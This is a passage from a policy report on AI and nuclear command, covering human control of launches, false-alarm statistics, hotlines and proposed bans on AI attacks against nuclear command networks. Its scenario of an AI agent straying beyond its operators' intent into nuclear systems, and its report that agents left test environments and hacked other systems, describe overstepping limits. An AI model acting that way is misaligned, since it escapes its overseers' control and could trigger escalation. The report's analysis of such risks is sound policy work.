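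A nuclear force can allow only limited refusal. If launch crews felt free to ignore a valid order, a rival might doubt that retaliation would come, and striking first would look safer. The freedom to refuse therefore matters most for the people who judge the warning and for the leader who decides. For the leader, it means being offered the option to wait, with an honest account of which forces would survive the delay.

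### The temptation to give up control

A state might break the rule deliberately because a threat that no human can call off could be easier to believe. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing a nuclear threat to a machine would work in the same way, because the machine would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

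Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. One version of the warning did not mention nuclear use. In a second, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO disobeyed, and he would make the final decision himself. In a third, he made the same threat but announced that AI would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

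Everyone saw the vague warning first. Members of the public then read one of the two nuclear threats, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Participants | Did they think nuclear use more likely? | Were they less willing to defy the threat? | Did they expect more accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 percentage points |
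| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, slightly | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the human one. Participants who faced the automated threat read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might include an override. In those experiments, automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat.

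The MPs are the most interesting group because people like them would help decide a government's response. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a machine controlled the launch. Yet their support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate in that case and preferred not to take the risk. Another possible explanation they offer is that backing down before an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters.

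This is weak evidence that automation works. The MPs' answers moved by only 0.18 of a point on a seven-point scale, and a survey cannot show what they would do with missiles ready to fire. Most of the effect on credibility came from making the threat explicit. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' estimate of nuclear use by nearly four percentage points, and automation added about half a percentage point more. A leader could therefore get almost all of that gain by making an explicit threat while keeping control of the decision to strike.

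In the experiment, intelligence agencies assured the participants that the automatic system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government using such a system to coerce a rival would also have to prove that nobody could stop the system. The rival might not believe this, because the government would have every reason to keep a secret override.

The temptation is still worrying, because the gains from such a threat would come at once and the harms later. Compared with the vague warning, the explicit threats made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A leader who is losing a confrontation may not care much about British defence budgets years later. A government can withdraw any promise of human control by itself, and a desperate government has the strongest motive to do so.

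The public thought an automated system was much more likely to fire by mistake, but the MPs saw no significant difference, perhaps because they trusted a government to test such a system properly before using it. If leaders elsewhere share that confidence, fear of accidents will do little to restrain them. In this scenario the machine would have fired on detecting conventional aircraft, so a single radar error could have started a nuclear war.

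### Does the rule forbid anything?

A sceptic can say that governments accept the rule because they give up nothing by doing so. The Pentagon's first reaction supports this view, since officials there wondered why anyone would hand nuclear decisions to AI.

A ban is easiest to agree on before anyone wants what it forbids, and no nuclear power is known to be planning such a system. But Soviet planners once wanted something close to automatic launch, American writers have since proposed an AI version, and the British surveys suggest at least a weak reason for a government to try it as a threat. Attitudes have also changed quickly. McGuire told ChinaTalk that everyone now thinks daily about the risk his colleagues found so odd in 2021.

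The objection also applies mainly to the narrow version of the rule. McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a serious misreading of the American position. He expects AI to spread throughout nuclear command and to be very useful in early warning, and wants to exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons. A government that kept the broader promise, with people in real control of everything critical to "informing" a decision, would have to limit systems that its armed forces do want. That may be why governments have been slow to explain what the promise covers.

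The wording about "executing" could soon matter as well. Vaddi describes a president who approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the launchers. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The Biden–Xi statement would allow this even if the weapons were nuclear. Under the 2022 text, it would depend on whether choosing each target is "critical to executing" the president's decision. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now and that he is thinking about thirty years ahead. McGuire would ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, partly because the ban might be worth more than the small military advantage they would add.

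They are less strict about what happens once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire insists that a human decide on the first use of nuclear weapons, but expects that leaders would then delegate a great deal, and that AI might even make some decisions about further use. This may be realistic once hundreds of missiles are in the air, but it is a dangerous assumption if one side has fired a single weapon at a military target and both governments are still trying to stop. The next decision could then matter more than the first, and the American promise would require a person to make it, since it covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to begin it.

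## Allowing more time between a warning and a launch

A person who has to approve a launch can catch a machine's mistake only if they have time to question it. Governments could protect that time through their procedures, by refusing to launch on an AI-generated warning alone, requiring two independent kinds of sensor to agree, or setting a minimum time for deliberation. They could also change their nuclear posture, by keeping missiles at a lower level of alert or giving up launch on warning. Changes in posture have the advantage of not requiring a definition of AI.

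### How many minutes a leader has

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and a ballistic missile fired between India and Pakistan in less than 10. Leaders have only part of this time to decide how to respond. Suppose that detecting and assessing the launch takes 5 minutes, reaching and briefing the leader takes another 5, and sending the order and getting the missiles safely out of their silos takes 10. An intercontinental attack then leaves 10 minutes for the decision. If the missiles come from a submarine 15 minutes away, the leader would have to give the order within 5 minutes of their launch, before the briefing is finished.

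Confirming a warning uses up some of those 10 minutes. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, which may take around 10 minutes in an attack over the Arctic. If the radar data takes another 3 minutes to assess, a leader who waits for that assessment has about 7 minutes left.

Setting a minimum time for deliberation therefore partly decides whether a country can launch on warning. A 5-minute minimum would still allow it to launch on warning of an intercontinental attack, but a 15-minute minimum would rule out launching on warning of any attack.

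Some states seem to be moving towards launch on warning. Su and colleagues report that the United States suspects China of pursuing it, and that a retired Chinese missile officer has said China can retaliate before enemy warheads land. Some analysts think India is building the same option, because it now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews attach the warheads in advance. Su and colleagues have so far found no direct link between AI and these efforts.

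### How much one alarm proves

Imagine that on any given night in peacetime the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a night without an attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, or about once every three years. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01.

In 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack, so an alarm would be false about 99 times in 100.

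If a second sensor is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both will give a false alarm on only one night in a million. Two alarms together then mean a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. But if one AI model processes both feeds, and half of all false alarms appear in both, that chance is only about 2 per cent. The second alarm adds very little because it would accompany half of all false alarms anyway.

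| What the sensors report | Peacetime (prior chance 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior chance 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from a second sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, with half of false alarms shared | 2% | 95% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| One alarm, and an independent second sensor sees no attack | 0.01% | 9% |

Even a small share of false alarms common to both feeds makes confirmation much weaker. If only 1 false alarm in 100 appeared in both feeds, two peacetime alarms would mean a 47 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. Better accuracy may not make up for this. Suppose the shared model gave a tenth as many false alarms as the old software, but half of them appeared in both feeds. Two alarms would then mean a 16 per cent chance of attack, so two less accurate systems that failed independently would give far better confirmation.

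In a crisis, one alarm appears to mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensors are no more accurate than before. The figure is higher only because of the leaders' prior estimate of 1 in 100, which is a guess. If the true figure was 1 in 10,000, the same alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack. A forecasting model that exaggerated the danger could therefore make a later false alarm much more convincing.

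The last row of the table shows why leaders should wait for a second sensor even when the first seems conclusive. If the second sensor is independent and detects nothing, the chance of attack falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent.

### Keeping the second warning independent

Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, is more optimistic about combining the feeds. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he points out that American warning systems already process infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation. AI could assess an attack faster by comparing this data with records of past launches and intelligence on the enemy's readiness. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the present system.

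Long may be right about the total number of false alarms. A combined model could detect at once that the satellite and the radar disagreed. But its assessment would not count as a second source. If it already used intelligence on the enemy's readiness, a leader who then added his own worry about that readiness would be counting the same evidence twice. A military could get most of the benefit by having each sensor report separately through its own software and using the combined assessment as additional advice that cannot confirm an attack.

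The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of talks among experts from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, similarly recommends that where AI is used to detect threats, its output be compared with another source of input. It also proposes research into backup algorithms that do the same task but learn from different data. Different data may not make the algorithms independent, because both sets of engineers might rely on similar simulations of an attack. Independence is also hard to test. If an algorithm raised one false alarm per 1,000 cases, engineers would need about 100,000 cases to collect 100 false alarms, and if the backup shared 1 per cent of them, they would expect to find only one shared alarm.

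Two feeds that look separate may also depend on the same AI at an earlier step. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in intelligence and conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A rule against launching on an AI-generated warning alone would need such disclosure at every step, because an analyst's summary of a model's output can easily be mistaken for human evidence.

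A shared model is also a convenient target. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* warns that even non-state actors can now launch cyberattacks that could disrupt early-warning systems. A hacker who corrupted a model handling both feeds could fake both the warning and its confirmation.

A more cautious design would let AI question alarms but not raise them. The model could not then cause a false alarm, though an enemy who fooled it might get a real attack dismissed. Armed forces would probably object, since Su and colleagues report that fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack could push states to use more AI.

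### Firebreaks

Some of these measures are what arms control specialists call firebreaks, barriers that stop a fault in one part of a system from spreading. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, are running a project to design firebreaks, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's description of the project, calls past recommendations "tentative and scattershot". It promises a menu of specific policies but does not yet list any, so it is too early to judge them. The partners plan to assess the policies for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other countries' nuclear forces whether they would work elsewhere.

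Daryl Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, calls in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* for automated barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He and the Future of Life Institute also want AI for early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent a faulty or hacked warning model from sending a launch order by itself, but it would not stop a false alarm that people believed, because an officer would pass the warning to those who can order a launch.

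The Federation of American Scientists suggests an administrative barrier, under which agencies would not use a tool built for maintenance or sorting images in nuclear decision-making without a new review, new tests and new authorisation. This is easier to adopt than a technical barrier, and it addresses the more likely problem, which is that a headquarters may start to rely on a convenient tool without ever deciding to.

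### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

If AI cut detection and assessment from 5 minutes to 2, a leader facing an intercontinental attack would have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. The Future of Life Institute explains that a state faster than its rival has more time to make good decisions, but that if both sides optimise for speed, neither gains an advantage and both may hand more decisions to machines. Each side's faster planning and targeting would shorten the other's warning, so each would need AI just to recover the minutes it had lost.

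At a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington in February 2026, one panelist argued that slow responses help to calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels makes leaders move more slowly and with more restraint. In its report, the federation contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which presents adopting AI as a race, and suggests that the government avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis.

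If a minimum time ran from the enemy's launch rather than from the end of the assessment, the leader could keep the minutes saved by faster software. In the example above, the last safe moment to order a launch is 20 minutes after the enemy fires. A government could decide that no order was valid before minute 15. Faster software would then give the leader longer to consider the evidence without allowing a launch before minute 15, and the land-based missiles would still get away in time. The rule would not help against missiles from nearby submarines, which would land before minute 15.

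### Waiting for the first explosion

A state that gives up launch on warning promises not to retaliate until at least one warhead has exploded. This is the surest protection against a false alarm, because the alarm is shown to be false when no warhead lands within about half an hour. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Lower alert levels add a physical delay. A state can store warheads away from their missiles, or remove a part that takes hours to replace. Britain says its submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends such steps to allow more time for nuclear decisions. The Rome Declaration, an appeal that Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July 2026, also asked for longer decision times.

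The military objection to waiting is that a state could lose its land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos whose locations an enemy knows. The enemy has little reason to attack the silos if it expects the missiles to be launched before its warheads arrive, but it may be tempted if it expects them to still be there. Congress seems to share this concern. The Arms Control Association reports that Congress requires the United States to keep at least 400 "operationally available" land-based missiles indefinitely. Taking most of them off alert might conflict with that law.

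Supporters of waiting reply that a state with survivable submarines can retaliate without its silo-based missiles. American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, so three fully loaded submarines could carry more warheads than all 400 of those missiles. Missiles launched on warning at the enemy's silos might hit silos that had already been emptied. An enemy could not count on a promise not to launch on warning, because a state that kept its missiles ready could still change its mind.

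The strength of this reply depends on how likely the attack seems. If the alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, launching makes sense only if losing the land-based missiles would be 99 times as bad as starting an unnecessary nuclear war, which is absurd for any country. If the chance is 91 per cent, launching makes sense if the loss would be at least a tenth as bad as such a war. The loss probably would not be that bad for the United States, since most of its ability to retaliate would survive. A state that keeps most of its weapons on land could reasonably think its own loss would be, especially if it thought AI had made its mobile launchers easy to find.

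The United States could make it safer for such states to wait by relying less on plans to destroy their forces. The Future of Life Institute blames this kind of targeting for much of the pressure to launch quickly. Elbridge Colby, who is leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy, reportedly wants to put less emphasis on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). He also reportedly wants more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war, which could give a rival new reasons to launch quickly.

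If countries lower alert levels by removing warheads from missiles, both sides might rush to put them back in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's rush for preparation to attack. A simple promise to wait avoids this risk, but a rival cannot see whether it is genuine. Taking silo missiles off alert while leaving submarines on patrol would be a reasonable compromise for countries that have enough submarines.

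### Hotlines and notices of AI incidents

A hotline can reduce the danger before any alarm sounds. If a rival's message lowered a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a single alarm would then raise that estimate to 9 per cent rather than 91 per cent.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. The 1963 hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. But in March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days, although the two armies had a hotline. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related military operations and think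 they could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan.

Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The article also describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline devoted to AI. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might take this for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to say quickly that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

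In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When they announced the channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or who would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of enforcement or verification.

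In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would require both governments first to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in the same article, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. That threshold could miss a very dangerous case, in which an AI agent enters an early-warning network and damages nothing. The victim might still conclude that someone was preparing to blind it before a strike. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also quoted there, says both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command.

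The message also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also have good reason to call it an accident. The message is more convincing if it arrives before the other side has found the intrusion, because an attacker would gain little by revealing an operation that was still secret.

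If Freeman is right about Chinese decision-making, the channel could help with a hacking incident that unfolds over several days but not with a missile warning that leaves 10 minutes. Triolo suggests giving the job to dedicated technical staff. They would save time only if both leaders authorised them in advance to send and acknowledge notices without asking anyone.

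## Barring AI operations against nuclear forces and their command networks

A hotline can help a government explain an AI intrusion after the other side has found it. Governments could also agree in advance not to use AI against certain targets, such as nuclear command networks, missile submarines and early-warning satellites. Negotiators would argue less about which AI systems are dangerous but would have to agree on a list of targets and on what counts as attacking them.

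The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that no agreement stops nuclear powers from targeting each other's ability to detect an incoming attack and decide how to respond. The closest precedent is the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which Su and colleagues suggest as a model for rules on military AI. It barred the two armed forces from interfering with each other's command networks in peacetime in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

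### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang also proposed the military hotline for AI.

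According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

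Sisson and Jiang agree about autonomous attacks on NC3, but Sisson's rule would let a general order an AI agent to disable China's warning radars. In May, Jiang (2026) suggested in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries explore a stricter limit, a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3 at all, including by poisoning their data. This would bind human commanders as well as machines, but it would not protect an old radar computer that contained no AI.

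Other experts have proposed different limits. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier paper from the same dialogue, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl responded to Sisson by suggesting a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with NC3. The Future of Life Institute proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT renounce all cyberattacks on NC3 and on their crisis communication channels. It also asks them to avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself because an algorithm has predicted an attack.

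| Proposal | AI attacks NC3 without an order | A person orders an AI attack on NC3 | Human hackers attack NC3 without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson, September 2026 | Banned | Allowed | Not covered |
| Jiang, September 2026 | Banned | Not clearly covered | Not covered |
| Jiang, May 2026 | Banned if the target is an AI system | Banned if the target is an AI system | Banned if the target is an AI system |
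| Kahl | Banned | Banned | Not covered |
| Future of Life Institute | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Sisson's rule is the easiest for armed forces to accept, because it would leave commanders every option they might want. It would make accidents less likely but would do little to reassure a rival, who cannot see whether a person or a program started an attack. Kahl's pledge would reassure a rival more. But as hackers come to use AI for almost everything, a ban on AI interference will amount to a ban on all interference, so armed forces will resist it.

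By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is well placed to consider them because it already handles AI, and China's disarmament ambassador said in June that weapons should remain under human control. But China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for military AI, and President Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

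In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation would begin without human involvement. This comes close to Sisson's rule. A deliberate attack on a nuclear command network would surely count as major, but an intrusion by an AI agent that entered the network while doing something else might not.

### An intrusion into a shared network

A three-year study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies warned that cyberattacks on nuclear systems could start a conflict. Both countries underestimated this risk and had no effective way to manage it, the South China Morning Post reported. A hypothetical crisis between two nuclear powers, A and B, shows how it could happen:

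1. Officers in A tell an AI agent to map the network that B uses to direct its conventional missiles. The agent gets in through a contractor's software.
2. The same network carries some of B's nuclear orders and warning data. A's officers do not know this, and the agent follows a connection into the nuclear part.
3. B's technicians find the agent. They cannot tell whether it is collecting information or waiting to block a launch order.
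4. B's automated defence responds before they have an answer. It disconnects the affected servers, which cuts off some of B's own warning data, and disables the computer in A that seems to be controlling the agent.
5. That computer also supports A's early-warning system. A's leaders now see an attack on their nuclear command, while B's leaders see an intruder and a gap in their warning data.

If an AI agent goes further than its operators intended, two governments could each have reason to think an attack has begun, even though nobody ordered one. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems, so this kind of overreach is realistic.

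B's uncertainty in step 3 is hard to remove. The Diplomat's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) explains that spies and attackers use the same techniques to break into a network and differ only in what they do afterwards. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that even if technicians showed that a program could only spy, the intruder might use the same security hole to introduce a more harmful program. Finding and closing the hole could take longer than leaders are willing to wait.

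Acton suggests that if the United States thought Russia was attacking its early-warning system during a war, it might conclude that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before launching a nuclear attack. American policy explicitly allows a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems.

Sisson's rule would not have prevented the intrusion, because A's officers ordered only espionage. It might have prevented step 4 if the two governments had agreed that an automated counterattack needs human approval. A defence that only disconnects B's own servers is safer, though it should not be able to cut off early-warning data without human approval.

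A complete ban on intrusions has a less obvious problem. Suppose B's leaders think there is a 1 in 100 chance that A is preparing a first strike. If A were preparing one, it would be in B's network 90 per cent of the time; if it were not, it would still be there 30 per cent of the time, to spy. If B finds every intruder, a discovery means that the chance of a coming strike is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03.

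Suppose that a ban cuts ordinary spying to 1 per cent of the time, but a state preparing a first strike would ignore it. B would find intruders far less often, but each discovery would mean a 48 per cent chance of a strike. A ban that tolerated spying would avoid this effect, but B's technicians would still have to work out whether an intruder was spying or preparing a strike. The better compromise is probably to ban attacks, keep autonomous agents out of NC3 even for spying, and tolerate the human-directed spying that states will do anyway.

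### Limiting damage in war

States that promised not to attack nuclear command networks would give up useful intelligence and military options. Lindsay (2019) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an adversary has reasons to enter these networks, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to help destroy nuclear forces in wartime. The United States has long pursued "left-of-launch" operations, which use hacking or electronic warfare to stop enemy missiles before they take off. If nuclear war seemed unavoidable, a president would want to use any available means of delaying some of the enemy's missiles.

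Acton thinks a cyber "kill switch" that could permanently shut down an enemy's nuclear command is fanciful. At best an attacker would get a "pause button", because the victim would have backup systems and could eventually find ways to launch without electronics. A pause could still give the attacker time to destroy more missiles and make the retaliation less coordinated, and so easier for missile defences to intercept. But nobody can properly test such a weapon in advance, since it has to fit a particular network and stops working once the victim finds it.

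This makes the capability tempting but unreliable, and therefore dangerous. The war games in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggest that having ways into an enemy's nuclear network is linked to inadvertent nuclear use, and that misplaced confidence may play a part. They also link weaknesses in a state's own network to accidental use. Acton describes one way this could happen, in which a state that fears hacking removes the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches because an enemy might use them to block authorised ones.

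The case for giving up such attacks is therefore stronger than it looks to military planners. The attacker gains an uncertain delay, while the target may respond in peacetime in ways that make its weapons easier to fire by mistake. Spying is different because it can also reassure. A government that can see its rival's missiles still in their garrisons has less reason to fear an attack.

### Targets that serve two purposes

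Even governments that accept the principle would struggle to list the protected targets. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem": the same AI software is likely to be in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell which drones or satellites contain it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the same exchange, thinks separating conventional from nuclear delivery systems is often technically impossible. He would put more effort into interpreting incidents as they happen.

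Shared systems are also legitimate targets in a conventional war. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) warned that China or Russia would have strong incentives to strike American early-warning systems because those systems also support conventional operations. States would not accept the rule for long if a rival could protect a whole network by running some nuclear traffic through it.

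Jiang wants the two countries to explore how to identify and avoid the shared nodes whose loss could cause a misunderstanding. A complete list would help an attacker, so a sensible start would be objects that everyone can already see, such as early-warning satellites and large radars. Each side would promise not to attack these objects by physical, electronic or cyber means. The promise would leave out the hidden communication links that matter most for sending launch orders, but neither side would have to reveal a secret.

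### Missile submarines

AI that tracks submarines could threaten a state's ability to retaliate, so some limits would protect the submarines directly. Su and colleagues see a need to minimise undersea encounters and suggest building on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. A stricter rule could forbid navies from trailing missile submarines, or it could create sanctuaries near a state's coast where its rivals would not deploy submarine-hunting ships, drones or seabed sensors. A submarine in a sanctuary would be safer even if AI made submarines easy to find in the open ocean.

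The United States has usually been better at tracking submarines than its rivals, which may give it less reason to agree, but that could change. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American submarines and argued for mobile land-based missiles as a backup. China is reportedly planning an "Underwater Great Wall" of uncrewed vehicles at narrow passages, which could expose enemy submarines or even ram them.

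Navies would object that they need the same sensors to find attack submarines, which threaten their aircraft carriers. A ship's crew may have to follow a submarine for some time before they know which kind it is. Limiting the number of drones in an area would be more practical than banning tracking, because a few drones could protect a carrier but could not follow every missile submarine at once.

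Territorial claims are another obstacle to limiting submarine tracking. Jiang proposes that a ban on uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons begin in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later expand worldwide. Negotiators could introduce limits on submarine tracking in the same way. But the United States would probably refuse a Chinese submarine sanctuary in the South China Sea, because agreeing to one could look like accepting China's claims there.

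### Satellites

States have made more progress on anti-satellite weapons. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that hit satellites. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with China and Russia opposed, to call on all states to do the same. The promise is easy to monitor because such a test leaves a cloud of debris, but it does not stop a state from keeping the missiles or using them in war.

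It also leaves out jamming, lasers and hacking, where AI would probably help an attacker more. Jiang considers these particularly dangerous because their effects can be reversible and hard to attribute, so a state might use them to probe its rival in a crisis. If an early-warning satellite stopped sending data for ten minutes, its operators might not know whether it had a fault or was under attack.

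American and Russian arms treaties once protected some satellites by forbidding each side to interfere with those the other used to check compliance. The last such clause lapsed with New START. Governments could revive the clause and name early-warning satellites in it. They could also set a minimum distance for other satellites to keep from them. Jiang complains that satellites from Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet network, have repeatedly come close to China's space station without China knowing why. A distance rule would apply whatever a satellite's purpose, and telescopes and radars could check compliance.

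### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The main precedent for limiting missile defence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It banned defences covering a whole country. Each side could protect two areas, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down in 1976, soon after completing it.

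The treaty's logic rests on how many missiles would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based long-range missiles in 1972. If the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of them, 100 interceptors that never missed could not have stopped all of the remaining 150, but a larger defence might have.

Other provisions made it harder to build a large defence quickly. Neither side could develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide interceptors over its interior. Neither side could test air-defence missiles against long-range missiles.

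The treaty held for thirty years largely because neither side gave up much by keeping it. Interceptors worked badly, and adding missiles cost less than stopping them. Violations were also visible, since large radars take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled the site. President Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space strained the treaty in the 1980s, but the technology was not ready and Congress restricted the tests.

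By the late 1990s many Americans worried more about North Korea, which fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. A defence against even a few North Korean missiles would have to cover the whole United States, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide defences, however few interceptors they used. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators had agreed on speed limits for interceptors and test targets to distinguish permitted regional defences from banned systems, but the agreement never took effect. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended six months later.

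The immediate consequences were mild. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but not a threat to Russia, and the United States later built only 44 land-based long-range interceptors. The later effects were worse. When Putin presented Poseidon and other new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to the withdrawal. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* reports that Chinese scholars treat missile defence and cyber operations as factors in strategic stability. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese analysts expect China to respond to American use of AI by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at getting through defences.

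The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a useful model because it limited radars, interceptors and tests, but not software. A defence with 100 interceptors cannot stop 300 missiles, however good its software is. A new agreement could likewise cap interceptors in orbit or submarine-hunting drones without requiring inspectors to read code. A limit on cyber operations will depend much more on trust, because an AI agent can carry them out using only computers that a state already owns.

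A cap on interceptors is unlikely soon, because the United States is expanding its missile defences through Golden Dome. The obstacle that ended the ABM Treaty also remains, since a defence large enough to stop North Korea's growing arsenal could worry China, which has far fewer nuclear warheads than Russia.

### States and companies outside the agreement

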